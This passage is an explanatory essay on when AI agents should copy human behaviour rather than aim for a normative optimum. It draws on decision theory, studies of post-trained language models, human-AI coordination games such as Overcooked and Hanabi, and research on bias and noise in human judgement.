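# When should AI agents match human behaviour? Criteria for deciding domain by domain

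## What does it mean for an agent to match human behaviour, and what is the alternative?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as driving a car or placing an order, without a person approving each step. Its developers have to decide whether it should do what people do in the same situation or what is best by some standard. The two are often the same, but not always. At a stop sign on an empty road, for example, many drivers slow to walking pace, look both ways and roll through, although the traffic code requires a full stop. A self-driving car trained to copy drivers will roll through, while one trained to follow the code will stop. Better engineering won't remove this difference, because each car is already doing what its developers intended.

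Carmakers have had to settle this case, and similar ones arise in other fields. A program that sorts emergency patients can send them where experienced nurses would, or where similar patients have fared best. A shopping agent can buy the way its owner buys, or look for the lowest price. The right answer may differ between these cases, so it makes sense to ask the question domain by domain. A domain is a kind of task together with its setting, such as motorway driving or bail decisions. Human conduct is what a stated population of people does in a task, with all its variation. A normative benchmark is a standard that ranks actions as better or worse regardless of what people do, and the normative optimum is the action that ranks highest on it.

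### Describing, idealising and advising

Decision theorists faced this choice long before anyone built such agents. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, divided the study of decisions into three kinds of account. Descriptive accounts cover how people actually decide, and they succeed if they fit people's choices. Normative accounts cover how an idealised, fully rational person would decide, and they succeed if their principles are acceptable as an ideal of rational choice. Prescriptive accounts advise real people, who have limited attention and mixed feelings, and they succeed if they help those people decide better.

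An experiment by McNeil, Pauker and Tversky, described in the same chapter, shows how much these can differ. The experimenters asked 1,153 patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Treatment A killed 10 patients in 100 during treatment, and 38 were alive after five years. Treatment B killed nobody during treatment, but only 26 were alive after five years. The experimenters gave some people these figures as survival rates and others the same figures as death rates. Among those who read survival rates, 37% chose treatment B, compared with 61% of those who read death rates.

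A descriptive model of these people has to reproduce the 24-point swing, while a normative model has to rule it out, since both groups had the same information. The prescriptive question of what to do with an actual patient was hard to answer. When the experimenters showed both wordings together, the answers were close to those from the death wording, perhaps only because deaths are more striking. Most people who saw that they had contradicted themselves were willing to change an answer, but they didn't know which one. An agent that faithfully copied this population would recommend a different cancer treatment depending on a leaflet's wording.

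Bell and colleagues also point out that an objection to a normative model is not necessarily an objection to a descriptive one, or vice versa. People often overlook this when arguing about AI. The fact that drivers roll through stop signs does not show that the rule against it is bad. And even if the rule is good, a car that obeys it may not interact smoothly with other drivers.

A version of this split appears in AI research, where Russell and Norvig's textbook scheme, described in the survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), treats acting like a human and acting rationally as separate goals. The usual objection to acting like a human is that it limits performance. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person it imitates, and when imitation does produce superhuman results, they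 typically come from acting faster and more consistently than people do. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raises a moral version of the objection. People judge an act as less ethical when they dislike how it turned out, and an agent that imitates people will do the same. It is hard to judge either objection without knowing what the agent is supposed to imitate.

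### Four things "match humans" can mean

Suppose that of 100 drivers at the empty stop sign, 25 stop, 65 roll through at about 8 km/h, and 10 barely brake and cross at 30 km/h. A self-driving car could arguably match them in at least four different ways.

One car matches the full spread of human behaviour. It stops on a quarter of its visits and barely brakes on one in ten. Nobody would sell that car, but an engineer would need it to simulate traffic for testing other cars. Another car matches the average and crosses at about 8 km/h every time, so its behaviour doesn't reflect the people who stop or those who barely brake. A third car does what a careful practitioner would do, meaning a competent driver who is paying attention. This is close to the legal standard of care, the conduct the law requires of someone whose carelessness could injure others. The last car does what people approve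 of when asked how one ought to drive. It probably stops, though many of the people who approve of stopping presumably roll through themselves.

Experiments also show that an agent can match human behaviour under one of these readings but not another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares agents built on large language models with people in a repeated social dilemma, a game in which members of a network repeatedly decide whether to cooperate with their neighbours. The agents reproduced the way cooperation developed across the group. They did not fully reproduce the distribution of individual behaviour, and the rules by which they responded to their neighbours differed from the human rules, in some cases qualitatively. A check of the group's level of cooperation alone would have missed these differences. The simulations also included random players,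 and the results suggest that a faithful model of human cooperation may need to include inconsistent or unstrategic play.

An average can even describe nobody. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The Dress", a photograph of a dress that some people see in one pair of colours and others in another. The pooled answers make the population look unsure, although each viewer is adamant. Ying, Collins and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of treating the spread as though it came from one inconsistent person. A given person's errors tend to go together, so an agent that draws each action afresh from the whole population behaves like no member of it. In the stop-sign case, some drivers usually stop and others usually don't, but a car that matches the spread switches between the two behaviours.

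The difference between what people do and what they approve of is clearest when an agent acts for one particular user. Most people are risk-averse in most circumstances, meaning they will give up some expected gain to avoid a gamble. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses whether an agent deciding for such a person should be risk-averse too. The paper reasonably treats this as unsettled, though the answer at first seems to be yes. Some people stand by their caution on reflection, while others regard it as a weakness they would like help with. Two users with identical past choices could therefore want different agents.

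All four targets differ from performing as well as people do. An agent is human-like if it acts as people do, errors included, and human-level if it scores as well as they do by any method. Ying and colleagues make the same distinction. A system that solves mathematics problems correctly by non-human methods is human-level without being human-like, while one that makes the same mistakes as people, in the same proportions, may be human-like even if it scores lower. They compare only behaviour, since a machine can give human-like answers even if its inner workings are nothing like a brain's. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) calls "humanlikeness" a suitcase word, meaning one that covers unrelated ideas, and recommends that developers name the specific features they intend. Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation on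 video games, traces human-likeness to three separate foundations: bodily limits, psychology, and social convention. A game character could have human reaction times but ignore all the courtesies that players show each other.

### Which humans, and measured how

To say that an agent matches human behaviour, we need to specify which people it matches. Psychologists have long drawn their subjects from a narrow population that Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan labelled WEIRD in 2010 (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) reviews evidence that language models learn the same slant from internet text. An agent designed to match human behaviour as recorded in these sources may therefore match only a minority of people.

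Carefully chosen human baselines can still draw on very different populations. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human cognition, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, uses 24 paid specialists, many of them recently at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two specialists attempt each task, and the best attempt becomes the baseline. Both choices are defensible, but reaching "human-level" on one baseline is almost no evidence of reaching it on the other. The best of two or more expert attempts is also hard to beat, which makes it a poor guide to what a typical expert would do.

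Motivation can also affect how well people perform in a study. *ChatBench* (2025), which tests people answering questions alone and with chatbots, ran one pilot with 100 participants who earned a flat fee and another with 60 who also earned money for correct answers. Paying for accuracy raised the mean score in 19 of 27 comparisons, where chance alone would give 13 or 14. The effect is modest, the groups were small and the comparisons overlap, so the result deserves little weight as a measurement, but its direction is what one would expect. Bored participants make people look less capable than they are, and an agent trained to copy them would learn to perform at that lower level.

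Humans and AI systems also have to be tested under equal conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and access to tools. *TasteVal* also gives experts and AI systems the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant, but forbids the experts to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, complained that machine learning had no agreed way of doing this, and proposed one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological risk tests, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers with no human baseline have to explain why.

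Most of these rules are for comparing scores. To test whether an agent matches human behaviour, researchers also need to record the whole distribution of human responses rather than just the mean, preferably with each person's degree of confidence. Ying and colleagues showed how much is lost without this. They took 30 questions from each of nine well-known AI benchmarks, on matters such as irony, moral permissibility and social support, and put them to 117 online participants. Each question had one official answer, and people agreed with it 69.7% of the time on average. On social support the figure was 45%, below the 50% that guessing would produce, so a model with full marks on that benchmark would disagree with participants more often than it agreed. For example, the official answer to one question classed the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive,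 but participants placed it at 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

### The choice developers already make

Developers of language models constantly choose between the two targets, usually without considering the question. They first train a base model, which only predicts the next word in a large body of text that people wrote, mistakes included. They then train it further into a useful assistant, called a post-trained model, by favouring answers that are correct or that users like.

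*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures how post-training affects behavioural alignment, the degree to which a model's responses match human conduct in the same situations. This is narrower than "alignment" in AI safety, which concerns compliance with human preferences and values. The paper's dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one, the participant has to press one key for real English words and another for invented ones, and wrongly classifies "seaplane" as invented. A model scores better if it predicts that mistake.

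The measure works as follows. The model reads the transcript up to the point where the person responds, and assigns a probability to the response that the person then gave. The researchers take the negative logarithm of that probability and average it over all N responses:

NLL = −(1/N) × Σ log p(response | transcript so far)

A lower value means a closer match. The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, reached 1.557. If the logarithms are natural, this corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% on what the person actually did. That result is better than it sounds, because some responses are free text with thousands of possibilities.

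The researchers then compared base models with their post-trained versions in three openly available model families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. In almost every pairing, the base model predicted people better. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation around them. It was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. All three gaps are small, since by the usual convention even 0.2 is a small effect. The gaps are also growing. For instruction-following Qwen models, the gap rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

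The gap was widest in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, and in reasoning. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives the averages as 0.18 and 0.12, against 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that the reasoning gap arises because people reason with shortcuts and biases, which base models pick up and training for correct answers then overwrites. They also checked whether the gap arose only because post-trained models give the same answer every time while people vary. If so, post-trained models would still pick the most common human answer as often as base models do, but they picked people's answers less often.

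The study measures how far assistants are from people, and they could move away from people in many directions, so it doesn't prove that they have moved toward the normative optimum. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) extend the question to strategic games and list conflicting earlier findings. Language models predict more rational behaviour than people show, but instruction training has also introduced cognitive biases that the base models lacked.

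Whether the drift is bad depends on what the model is used for. Binz and colleagues regard it as a problem for anyone who wants simulated people, whether to train psychiatrists on difficult cases, plan lessons or try out a policy before enacting it. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality and other details barely helped (the effect ran from −0.02 to 0.02). Centaur, a model tuned on part of the same data to match human behaviour, improved by 0.28 on tasks outside its training set, so post-training does not in itself cause the drift. But someone who asks an assistant for a proof wants a valid one, without the error a typical student would make.

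Separating prediction from action resolves much of this dispute. Psych-201 tests whether a model can predict what a person will do, not how the model itself acts. A self-driving car should know that the driver across the junction is likely to roll through, but it doesn't have to do the same. The loss of predictive accuracy is therefore a problem for any agent that works among people, including one that should never copy them. But a single average across hundreds of experiments can't determine whether agents should act like people in domains as different as driving, bail and shopping.

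Ying and colleagues appear to come closest to a published criterion. They hold that human-likeness matters most in subjective tasks with no normative standard of correctness, such as judging humour or social appropriateness, and that reproducing human errors may be counterproductive where such a standard exists, as in theorem proving. They leave open which applications would benefit. The criterion is sound but incomplete, because at the stop sign a clear standard exists and the drivers behind still have expectations. At least five considerations bear on the choice, and each has its own literature.

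- Research on human–robot interaction asks whether the agent has partners, people whose own results depend on anticipating it or working with it.
- The psychology of judgement asks how human error is distributed, and in particular how much of it is bias, which people share and which points the same way, and how much is noise, which varies between people or occasions and averages out.
- Work on measurement asks whether the normative benchmark is reliable enough to overrule what practitioners do.
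- Ethics and economics ask what the agent's behaviour does to third parties, who are neither its users nor its partners.
- Law asks who answers for the harm when an agent departs from accepted human practice.

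## Do people work better with an agent that behaves as a person would?

An agent has to fit the people it works with, but in several experiments the agents that fitted best did not imitate people. The experiments therefore support only part of the simplest argument for copying people. According to that argument, an agent's partners have had a lifetime of practice at predicting people and hardly any at predicting machines, so the agent should act in familiar ways even if it performs somewhat worse.

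### Optimal with whom?

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. In a two-player task, how well a policy works depends on what the other player does, so a policy can be optimal only with a particular partner. For many agents that partner is a copy of themselves, because developers train them by self-play, in which a program practises against its own copies. This method has produced programs that beat experts at Go and StarCraft.

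Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why self-play works in contests but can fail in shared tasks. In a contest, the program prepares for the strongest opponent, so human mistakes only help it. In their example, it would score 3 points against the strongest opponent and scores 7 when a human blunders. In a shared task, the program aims for the best joint result, which depends on the partner doing their half. It tries for 8 points, but the person makes the wrong move and both end up with 1.

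A robot's better method can lead to a worse result even if its human partner makes no mistake. Suppose two people who unload lorries together have a convention for dividing the work that is worth 7 points each time. A robot replaces one of them and has a method that is worth 10 points if the colleague adapts to it and 0 if the colleague carries on as before. If the colleague adapts with probability q, the new method is worth 10q points on average. In a single meeting, the robot should therefore depart from the convention only if the colleague is more than 70% likely to adapt.

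Over repeated meetings, the better choice depends on how quickly the colleague learns the new method. Over 20 meetings, the convention yields 140 points. If the colleague takes L meetings to learn the new method, it yields 10 × (20 − L) points, which is more than 140 only if L is below 6. Over n meetings, the new method yields more only if L < 0.3n.

That assumes the colleague learns eventually. If this is uncertain, the robot can try the new method for three meetings and go back if nothing has changed. A successful trial yields 170 points, a gain of 30, while a failed one loses 7 points per meeting, or 21 in total. The trial is worth making if the chance of success is above 21/51, about 41%. This threshold is much lower than 70%, but it depends on the colleague returning to the old routine without confusion.

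*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with almost the same payoffs. Two players want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, both get nothing. People who play this repeatedly often settle into taking turns. When the researchers paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two events, GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds, so they chose the same event only half the time.

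When asked to predict the other player's choices, GPT-4 got them right from the fifth round on, but it didn't use these predictions when choosing for itself. When the researchers told it to predict first and then choose, it began to alternate. They tried both versions on 195 people, who each played ten rounds of this game and ten of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the football-and-ballet game, people scored 0.74 points more on average with the version that predicted first. In the prisoner's dilemma, their scores hardly differed between the two versions.

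GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may not have this flaw. The difference between the games is more likely to last, because following a human convention helps most when the two players' choices have to match. However, people were also more likely to think the version that predicted first was human, so part of the gain may have come from how they treated it.

### Cooking with strangers

Most research on unfamiliar partners uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. In the research version, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, then plate and deliver it, as many times as they can before time runs out. Carroll and colleagues introduced the game as a test and compared three kinds of agent. The first kind learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of other programs. The second imitated recorded human play, from about 16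 games per kitchen. The third learned by trial and error with that imitation as its partner.

In simulation, where the partner was a separate model of human play, the self-play agents did worst, the imitator tended to fall in the middle, and the agent that had practised with the imitator did best. The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the imitator clearly beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly equalled the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens it also did better with people than people did with each other. The people did not play with the imitator itself, so the evidence for its middle ranking comes only from simulation.

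The winning agent expected a human partner, but its training rewarded it for soup and did not require it to behave like a person. The self-play agents' failures suggest why expecting a human partner helped. In one kitchen, they had learned to use only the top pot, and would wait for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would usually go round in only one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

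Carroll and colleagues also considered whether practising with the imitation helped only because its erratic behaviour exposed the agent to more situations, rather than because it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training a single agent on many different kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a set of agents by self-play across thousands of computer-generated kitchens and saved each one at early, middle and late stages of training, to get partners of different skill. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner.

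Seventy-three people played a short game with this agent and with each of five others, in random order. The new agent scored higher than all five, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in the two kitchens used in the test, while four of the other agents had. None of the six had been trained on human play.

This makes the more mundane explanation seem more plausible than it did in 2019. Experience with many ways of working can apparently provide much of the benefit that the earlier agent got from a model of people. Zhang and colleagues didn't include an agent trained on human data, so their results don't show that such data is useless.

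The new agent also adjusts to its partner in fairly specific ways. In one situation, when its partner is a well-trained program, it drops its onion in the nearest pot and relies on the partner to add another. When the partner is less trained, it walks to the fuller pot and fills it, so at least one soup starts cooking. Its internal estimate of a human partner's skill correlated loosely with how much Overcooked experience the person reported.

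Variety matters partly because people differ. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen and found that people's conventions varied considerably. Only one agent, which had trained with partners chosen for their different conventions, beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner, and only narrowly (p = 0.045). Telling an agent to behave as a person would is therefore not enough here, because some people go clockwise and others anticlockwise, and an agent that copies either group will collide with the other.

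People may also want something other than the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained with varied partners still added onions to the pot, making a mixed soup that nobody had ordered. The variety of its training partners didn't help because they had all played only for points.

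### Good scores and good partners

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is harder for strangers because players can barely communicate. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. Players can give only a few hints, so they have to infer more from each one than its literal meaning. Programs that train together invent their own codes for this. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human player would guess.

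The codes don't transfer even between programs. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired together. Later methods reduced the problem but didn't remove it. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) tested one agent that averaged 24.2 points with its own copy but 13.5 with a mixed pool of other programs. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17. The best hand-written agent at that time reached 15 with people.

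In a 2021 experiment, Siu and colleagues paired people with two agents. One followed hand-written rules based on common human conventions, while the other had learned the game by reinforcement learning, or trial and error for reward. The teams' scores didn't differ reliably, but people clearly preferred the rule-based agent.

The 2025 study followed this up with 241 people and eight agents, including one that moved at random. The team's final score again predicted only weakly which agents people liked. Three measures predicted this better: the variety of an agent's moves, how well it worked with other programs, and how often it made plainly good or bad moves. People seemed to mind moves that looked irrational, even when there may have been a reason for them.

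We can't tell from the study whether people want human-like partners, because Siu and colleagues had to leave out the agents that imitate human players, which their developers had not released. The rule-based agent from 2021 used the same conventions as people, but nobody had designed it to make the same mistakes.

Being easy to understand isn't enough to make an agent a good teammate either. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a study of performance and preference in mixed teams, people gave lower ratings to an agent that ignored their actions. They did so on almost every question, but not on whether they had understood its intentions. In the easier version of the task, they rated it as competent as two of the other agents. Many still said it was a bad teammate.

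Such preferences matter more when people can stop using the agent. Someone who can switch off an agent that annoys them will do so, and its excellent joint score will then be irrelevant. For a worker who has to use the system, the score is a better guide to results, though the annoyance is still a drawback.

Researchers have used chess to study agents paired with much weaker partners. McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020) built Maia, a set of chess programs that predict the move a person of a given rating would play, including blunders. Maia is an excellent model of a human partner, but that doesn't make it the best partner for a person. Hamade and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested whether other agents make better partners, using team versions of chess. In one version, chance decides before each move whether the strong or the weak teammate plays it. In another, one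 teammate names the type of piece and the other chooses the move.

A top engine is a poor teammate in these games because it steers towards positions that only another top engine could handle. Hamade and colleagues trained agents to allow for the weaker teammate. These agents were worse than the top engine at normal chess but beat it in the team versions. Their teammates were weaker programs such as Maia, not people, so the result covers differences in skill but not how people might adapt. Still, it fits the Overcooked finding that a good partner needs to model the person well more than it needs to share their habits.

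### When the agent changes

People also get used to one particular agent. Suppose a clerk checks 100 invoices a week with a program that classifies 80 correctly and gets the 20 in foreign currency wrong. The clerk has learned to do those 20 herself and gets 18 right, so together they get 98 right. After an update, the program classifies 90 correctly, including all the foreign ones, but it misreads 10 domestic invoices, which the clerk approves out of habit. She still does the foreign ones herself, so together they get 70 + 18 = 88 right, ten fewer than before, even though the program alone gets ten more right.

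Bansal and colleagues (2019) described this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, the new version is right on 70 of the 80 invoices that the old one classified correctly, so its compatibility is 87.5%. They found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates, and proposed a method that penalises new errors.

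The clerk's loss may be temporary, since she can learn where the new version makes mistakes. But she has to do so again after every update, and if the supplier changes the program each month, she keeps starting over. Her loss has nothing to do with human-likeness, because neither version errs as a person would. She did well with the old version because she knew its faults.

### Two ways to be easy to anticipate

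In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two ways a robot's movement can be easy to anticipate. A movement is predictable if it is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the movement.

When a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together, the predictable movement is a nearly straight line. But the start of that line looks much the same for either cup. An observer might see such a start in 60% of reaches for the right cup and 50% of reaches for the left. If both cups were equally likely beforehand, seeing it raises the probability of the right cup only from 50% to about 55%, which is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5).

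Now suppose the arm swings out wide to the right. This is unlikely whichever cup it is reaching for, with a probability of perhaps 10% for the right cup and 1% for the left. The observer's confidence in the right cup rises to 91%, or 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01). The swing is therefore much more legible than the straight line, though much less predictable.

A robot that copied someone reaching for a cup alone would probably take the straight line, since that person has nobody to signal to. This suits a partner who already knows the plan, but one who has to guess it may do better with the exaggerated movement, even though it looks less natural. Developers therefore need to know whether their agent's partners usually know the plan.

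An agent can also signal its plans without changing how it moves, as drivers do with indicators. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version of Overcooked that draws arrows on the screen to show where the agent will probably go next. Where such a signal works, it weakens the case for human-like behaviour, because partners get the information they need while the agent keeps its better policy.

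### People don't expect machines to act like people

The argument from familiarity also depends on people expecting a machine to behave as a person would. If they don't, an agent that behaves exactly like a person could still surprise them. This is probably the most serious objection to human-like agents as partners, and two experiments support it.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) used a game called the beauty contest. Each of three players picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. If the others choose at random, the average will be around 50, so a number near 33 seems sensible. But if the others have worked this out too, about 22 is better. A player who continues this reasoning to its end picks zero, though most people stop well before that.

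Seventy-two students played for real money, first against other students and then against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the language models. The share choosing zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to zero. Another four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, even though the game was a contest.

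The order of play is a weakness, since students may have improved with practice. In one of the four sessions, the relevant game against people came first. Without that session, the gap in the averages shrinks to about 4 points and is no longer statistically significant. Zero was still more common against the models (16.7% compared with 5.6%), but this difference is not statistically significant either.

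The students' expectations were also wrong, because both models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, had chosen 50. The mistake did not hurt the students' results, since any number below 50 wins when both models choose 50. Even if a student chooses zero, the target is about 22, which is closer to zero than to 50. In a shared task, the same misjudgement could leave both sides with nothing.

In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people each played 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4 Turbo. They were led to believe they were playing a person for 50 rounds, a rule-based program for 50 and a language model for 50. They cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the supposed person, 47.7% with the declared language model and 47.5% with the supposed rule-based program. They also took longer to decide when they thought they were facing a person.

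The sample is small, and the overall difference came mainly from the 15 men. GPT-4 Turbo also reacted to each player's moves, so a small early difference could have grown in later rounds. Even so, changing the label on the same model made a difference of about six percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that human-like behaviour alone makes people respond as they would to another person, and it suggests that an agent that discloses it is a machine may not get the 54%.

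Together, the two experiments suggest that developers should measure what partners expect of the specific agent they work with. What partners expect of other people is a poor substitute, and so is what they expect of "AI" in general, since the beauty-contest players were wrong about the models they faced. These measurements will go out of date as people gain experience and developers release new versions.

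### What to measure in a given domain

A developer should first find out how well partners can predict the agent. Carroll and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured the reverse, which is also useful: how well their agents predicted people. A developer could pause the task at random moments, ask partners what the agent will do next, and then repeat this with a person in the agent's place. If partners predict the agent as well as they predict the person, familiarity is no reason to make it more human-like. If they do much worse, a clearer signal from the agent or some training for partners may still take less work than changing the agent's policy.

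Tests of joint performance need real people. Simulated partners exaggerated the differences between agents in the first Overcooked study, probably because real people worked out how to deal with the stubborn agents. A fair test also includes pairs of people as a baseline. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) does this well. Its 94 participants each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. If the agent will join a group, the test should use a group, because two people who already understand each other may be less willing to adapt to a third member. Some teams in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) had two people and one agent.

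Developers also need to know how often the same partner will meet the agent and how quickly partners adapt. Usage records can supply the first number, but the second is harder to get because most experiments end before people have learned much. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used Overcooked games of 2,400 steps, compared with the 400 or 600 of many earlier studies, partly to give each team time to adapt. Even these games lasted only four minutes, so a developer who wants to measure adaptation over a month will have to run a trial of that length.

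The decision can reverse with these two numbers even when the payoffs stay the same. With the payoffs from the lorry example, a warehouse robot that works with the same person 250 days a year can have almost 75 bad days while its partner learns a better method and still come out ahead over the year. A delivery robot that passes each pedestrian once should keep to the local convention unless more than 70% of pedestrians would adapt on the spot. Robotaxis fall between these two cases, since a driver who has never met a particular car may have met dozens from the same fleet.

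## How does the pattern of human error change the answer?

An agent that copies people keeps the errors they share, but it can average out the errors that vary from person to person. One profession can therefore be a much better model for an agent than another that is equally accurate. Suppose plumbers and roofers both estimate what jobs will cost. Plumbers' estimates are £200 too low on average, with a standard deviation of £600. Roofers' estimates are £600 too low on average, with a standard deviation of £200. An agent that gave the plumbers' average estimate for each job would avoid most of their error, while one that gave the roofers' average would repeat nearly all of theirs.

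### Bias and noise

The arithmetic is short. The error in any one estimate is b + n, where b is the bias (the average error of the whole profession) and n is how far this estimate lies from the profession's average. Squaring it gives b² + 2bn + n². Over many estimates the middle term averages zero, because n does. The average of n² is the square of the standard deviation, which is the noise. So:

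mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Measured in hundreds of pounds, the plumbers have a bias of 2 and noise of 6, so their mean squared error is 2² + 6² = 40. The roofers' is also 40, but with a bias of 6 and noise of 2. A model of the average practitioner has the same bias but no noise, so it cuts the plumbers' error to 4 but the roofers' only to 36.

This reduction in error depends on copying the average estimate. An agent that reproduced the full spread of estimates would keep an error of 40 in both professions. A model of one plumber would usually have an error between those two levels, because it would remove her day-to-day inconsistency but keep her consistent differences from her colleagues.

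Noise is easier to measure than bias, because nobody needs to know the right answer. Several professionals judge the same case separately, and the organisation measures how much their judgements differ. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this a noise audit in their book *Noise* (2021). *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, describes one such audit at an insurance company. Its underwriters' prices for identical policies differed by a median of 55%, and its claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims by 43%. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%.

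Criminal sentences also vary widely. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a digest of the book, cites a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years. If that figure is the average gap and the sentences follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 3.1 years. The judges' shared bias would have to be larger than that to add more to the squared error than the noise does.

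But a noise audit can't show whether a profession is worth copying. It compares people only with each other, and judges whose sentences differ by three and a half years could all be too harsh. Variation is also sometimes welcome. In The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, Kahneman uses "noise" only for variability that nobody wants, as in courts and underwriting departments, where the outcome shouldn't depend on who handles the case. Disagreement among film critics isn't noise in this sense, and an agent that averaged their opinions would lose differences that readers value.

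### When the copy beats the original

If removing noise helps, a model of a person should sometimes do better than that person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on their scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted the ratings as a weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses, so the equation could capture only the psychologist's own method, applied the same way to every patient.

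Even so, 25 of the 29 equations predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they came from. The average correlation with the actual diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the equations, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. When Goldberg fitted each equation to a seventh of the patients and tested it on the others, it was more accurate than the psychologist 79% of the time, so the advantage did not depend on having hundreds of examples.

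Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. An equation fitted to this average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, and the equation, a weighted sum, couldn't capture everything the psychologists knew.

Later reviews suggest that gains from modelling a judge are common. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, a working paper, collected 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. People's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, compared with 0.64 for models of those people. The reason is visible in the formula that this research uses. If a weighted sum captures everything valid in someone's judgement, then:

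accuracy of the person = accuracy of the model × consistency

Consistency here is the correlation between people's judgements and the predictions of their own model. It averaged 0.80, and 0.64 × 0.80 is about 0.51. The actual figure of 0.55 is a little higher, partly because people use some valid information that the models miss. The 0.64 comes from a formula rather than tests on new cases, so it may slightly overstate how well the models do.

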